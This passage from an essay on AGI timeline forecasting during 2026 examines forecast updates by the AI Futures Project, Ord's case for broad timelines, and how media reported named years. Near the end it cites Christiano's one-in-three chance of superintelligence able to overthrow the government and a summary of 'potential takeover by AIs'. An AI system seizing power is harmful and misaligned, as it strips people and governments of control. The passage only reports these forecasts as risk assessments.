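| Cotra's own view | 15% | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Best-guess settings | 18% | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Aggressive settings | 45% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Someone who at first trusted Cotra and the rival equally would, after an early arrival, favour the rival by 77% to 23%. That is a real change, but Cotra could easily have been sensible and unlucky. If 2036 passed without arrival, the same person would favour her by 63% to 37%. A single event would be strong evidence against only the conservative settings, because they came close to ruling it out. By the same arithmetic, an early AGI could show only so much about Yudkowsky, whose position gave no probability to put in the table.

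A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable in general. That takes many forecasts, to check whether about 15% of the things she called 15% likely came true. Open Philanthropy did this for its grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) describes how staff assigned probabilities to a grant's milestones, often a year ahead, and later checked the results.

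An AGI forecast can similarly be checked through its model's inputs, which can prove right or wrong years before AGI arrives. Cotra's forecast for algorithms was far off, but her spending forecast was much better than that of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. In 2020 she expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. According to a commenter who defended the foundation in the LessWrong thread, superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, and did not expect a $300 million run until 2050.

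## Naming years in 2026

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project explained why its dates had moved later. By April the dates were moving earlier again, and Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

Three of their four reasons came from METR's measurements of task length. METR had released a new version of its test, the newest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and the two forecasters shortened their estimates of how long task length takes to double. Kokotajlo's went from five and a half months to four, and Lifland's to four and a half. The fourth reason was that Kokotajlo changed his mind about what an automated coder must be able to do. He had thought it would need to handle,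 with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, impressed him enough that he cut this to one year. At a steady four months per doubling, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months, so roughly a third of his shift came from this change of opinion.

### Grading the story and measuring the speed-up

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many dates and numbers, so its authors could grade it as the dates passed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting every prediction separately instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they thought was a worse indicator.

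If progress is slower than forecast, the time from publication to each predicted event lengthens in proportion. In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the step would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. In July the authors raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. They did not expect the pace to hold, because growth in computing power and staff will probably slow, though AI's help with research would speed progress up.

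By August the authors' estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also listed misses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The chapter for mid-2026 has China's government merging the country's AI projects, and they saw no sign of that. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

Their forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August, but they had changed the method and now preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about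 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The least certain input is today's uplift. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put their own at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, the method gives these dates:

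| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, about themselves | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods (task length, uplift and AI company revenue) gave him basically the same answer, but he had supplied the estimates for all three. The team tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but conceded that it might still have favoured its existing views.

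### What the authors now publish with a date

Like the January correction, the updates report each author's views separately from the other authors' views and from the model's output. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in August, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The August update also extends the charts of how the authors' AGI forecasts have changed since 2021.

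Its most useful addition for anyone comparing dates is a clear condition. The earlier forecasts had implied that they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. From August, every forecast assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the movement during the year may therefore reflect a clearer question. The milestone in the authors' summaries also changed, from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that makes human researchers dispensable:

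| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Assumes no slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 | unclear |
| April | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | unclear |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | yes |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | yes |

The *AI 2027* website, the project's best-known page, lags behind its forecast updates. After July, the site already linked to the project's next scenario, but the foreword by Kokotajlo and colleagues still directed readers who wanted "our latest forecasts" to a set dated 26 January 2026.

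### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord published his essay on broad timelines in March, between the January correction and the April update. He argued that most people should hold a distribution wide enough to include both early and late dates, rather than commit to either.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree by decades. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe they see the matter more clearly than nearly all the others, although when two equally well-placed people disagree, each is right about half the time. His second reason is that the forecasters themselves are unsure. He plots the 2023 forecasts for fully remote jobs by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil beside Kokotajlo's curve, and the three overlap a good deal although their medians are far apart. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord's own forecast, for AI that could transform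 the world, has an 80% interval that runs from three years to a century away.

Ord then divided Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms. It gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord thought that a policymaker who really understood the distribution would conclude that the forecaster had no idea when AI would arrive, since it might be next year or six terms from now. He admitted that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but preferred it to "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

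According to Ord, much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. One person says the world could change within a few years, another says ten or twenty years is more likely, and both are right on Ord's own forecast.

He warned that when a named year passes uneventfully, people dismiss those who named it and their wider community. He expected some of this in 2027 because many people had heard of the scenario and many outlets had reported it as a sharp prediction. He called it an illustrative scenario, although its stated goal was predictive accuracy. He also thought people working on AI risk should be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI came late.

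One reader rejected the advice, although he accepted the wide distribution. He gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, but thought most people should still plan for early dates. He argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people will have prepared for it, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. He also thought that work aimed at early arrival tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less likely to be useful if AI comes early.

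Ord already answers this kind of argument in the essay, with an example about writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of coming sooner. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so a large enough benefit can still justify writing it. He agreed that early dates deserve extra weight, but the two differ over how much.

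Another reader objected to the milestone because people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over" the world, as they now argue about whether AGI exists. Ord agreed that his definition was vague but saw problems with precise ones too. If the test is AI doing 99% of remote jobs, the date may depend on a few remaining jobs that the law reserves for humans. A vague milestone also weakens his warning a little, because a forecast year can be publicly proved wrong only if people agree on what should have happened in it.

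### Looking for one honest sentence

A reader commented under the essay that he found distributions natural but could not use them with friends. When he told them that he didn't know, but that AI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, they found this "pathetically vague". Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The reader thought this would work for policymakers but not for his friends.

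Ord's sentence gives two dates and a rough probability for each, which is much more than a headline year does, but it is still not quite true of the people it describes. Ord's own median of 2038 only just satisfies the second half, and Erdil, one of his examples, doesn't satisfy it, with a median of 2045 for the automation of remote work. In the first half, "can't rule out" suits Ord's one in five but is too weak for the nearly even odds implied by Kokotajlo's median at the time, which was 2030.

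Someone else proposed giving three dates, by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of the event. They noted that American universities publish applicants' test scores as a similar range, and that families manage to understand it. The first reader replied that three dates would only add confusion for more than 90% of people. Wider ranges are even harder to say aloud. Another comment gave the 80% intervals for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which ran from 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and from 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. These intervals are fair reports of what the two men believed, but a listener could easily take them as a sign of ignorance.

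### The case for a named year

Lifland gave the authors' side in an AXRP interview published in August but recorded before some of that year's updates. He thought nobody had worked through a plausible future to the end. In his view, a concrete story gives critics particular events to reject, and it reaches more readers because people finish it and find it more pressing than an abstract argument.

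The plan succeeded in drawing attention. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Most of it was positive, including some from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. He thought it had moved many people towards its message that AI "could happen quickly". Readers who came to AI safety through the story probably had a clearer picture of the danger than those who came by other routes. Lifland said the title had contributed to a stronger focus on dates than the team had anticipated, with some people fixing on 2027 exactly and others annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. He was also disappointed that so few good alternative scenarios had followed.

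Lifland was reporting impressions, and nobody has measured what readers believed afterward. His reasons also support putting dates in the story more than putting one in the title. Critics could have disputed the same events, and the authors could have graded the same predictions, if AI 2027 had used Kokotajlo's third-choice title, which had no year. The year in the title could add attention and a sense of urgency, but Lifland's account doesn't show how much of either came from the title rather than the story.

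The risk Ord described also depends on whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress, and only company leaders had mostly expected faster progress. Anyone who had allowed six to eighteen months for what the leaders promised in six would have done well. This makes an early date look less reckless than it did in 2025. But Todd scored near-term progress, and a forecaster who underestimates next year's models can still predict AGI too early.

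### A title year that is a target

The project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The year in its title is a policy goal, as the scenario proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a deal between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Under the deal, several companies in several countries advance slowly and share everything except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Thomas Larsen said development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

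Before the new scenario had a name, Lifland had told AXRP that *AI 2027* was a prediction and that the new scenario would be at least partly a recommendation, with an American government that acts as the authors hope. In the story, AGI would still arrive in roughly 2030 by default. The 2040 in the title is therefore a goal, and no author has given it as a median or a most likely year. Because the two titles have the same form, someone who knew only the titles could conclude that the group had moved its date thirteen years later, in the same summer that its forecasts moved earlier.

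Axios did not make that mistake, and neither did the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, which explains the plan as a delay from 2030 to 2040. Its full headline is less careful with the forecast, saying in translation that Kokotajlo risked everything to give a warning and that "it will begin in 2028". In the article, he puts the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and a wave of mass unemployment starts between 2028 and 2030. The headline leaves out the probability and seems to state the early end of the unemployment range as a fact. This error differs from the one newspapers made in January, when they compared an old most likely year with a new model run.

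### 2027 returns to a title

The largest move of the year came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Applying the same 80% to METR's range gives 1.24 to 2.6. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of reaching 1.7 by November below 4%.

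They concluded that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, although in August they had judged reality slower than the story. The August figure averaged many measures and the November one covers only AI's effect on the pace of research, so both can be right. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
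| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each step in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rows depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. The authors published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not confidently explain why their August model had been wrong.

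*Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* is better supported than the 2025 title, since all the authors now thought the superhuman AI researcher would more likely than not arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so none of them can have put more than 65% on superintelligence by the end of 2027, the date in the story.

The title also omits the condition that nobody slows the work. A reader who sees a one-in-four chance of a long enough slowdown would lower an author's 60% to 45%, which changes "will happen" to "probably won't". The omission matters because the same post urges companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown. The title's "after all" fits Kokotajlo, who was returning to an old median, but not Lifland, whose medians had never been that early.

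In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found METR's result unsurprising. He argued that people who sharply changed their dates in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about themselves. He also noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part an outsider would most want to check.

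### The last weeks before 2027

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew the opposite conclusion from figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research tasks are messier than test questions, and the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it had not published comparable detail, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone. The two also measure different things, since AI could double the pace of research by doing huge numbers of short tasks well while remaining poor at long ones. If so, Naam's figures are evidence against an early date for AI that needs no human researchers, but METR's estimate can still be correct.

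By then Mowshowitz worried instead that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he advised against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and equally against plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year. Ord, whose dates were much later, had recommended something similar in March.

Journalists could choose from many other forecasts that named 2027. Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable* covers an interview with Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher who expected "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years, or roughly the end of 2027. The article gives his definition and makes clear that the forecast is his own, not the company's. It gives no uncertainty range for the 1.3-year figure, even though the figure is stated to a tenth of a year.

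According to Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian report, a leaked investor letter by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts AGI between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, provided that no serious technical obstacle or regulation gets in the way. The report's headline changes this to "superintelligence by 2028", a harder milestone, and omits the condition. The report also reproduces a New Yorker post of 1 December, in which Aschenbrenner calls the coming year "the last year that anything in modern life still feels a little normal". Because the post doesn't predict a specific event for 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether he was right.

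Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Unlike a single year, this forecast includes a milestone, a period, a probability and a condition, and it still fits in one sentence. A few days earlier, in his post on the new timelines, Mowshowitz had summarised Christiano's view as "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months", which kept the period but omitted the probability.
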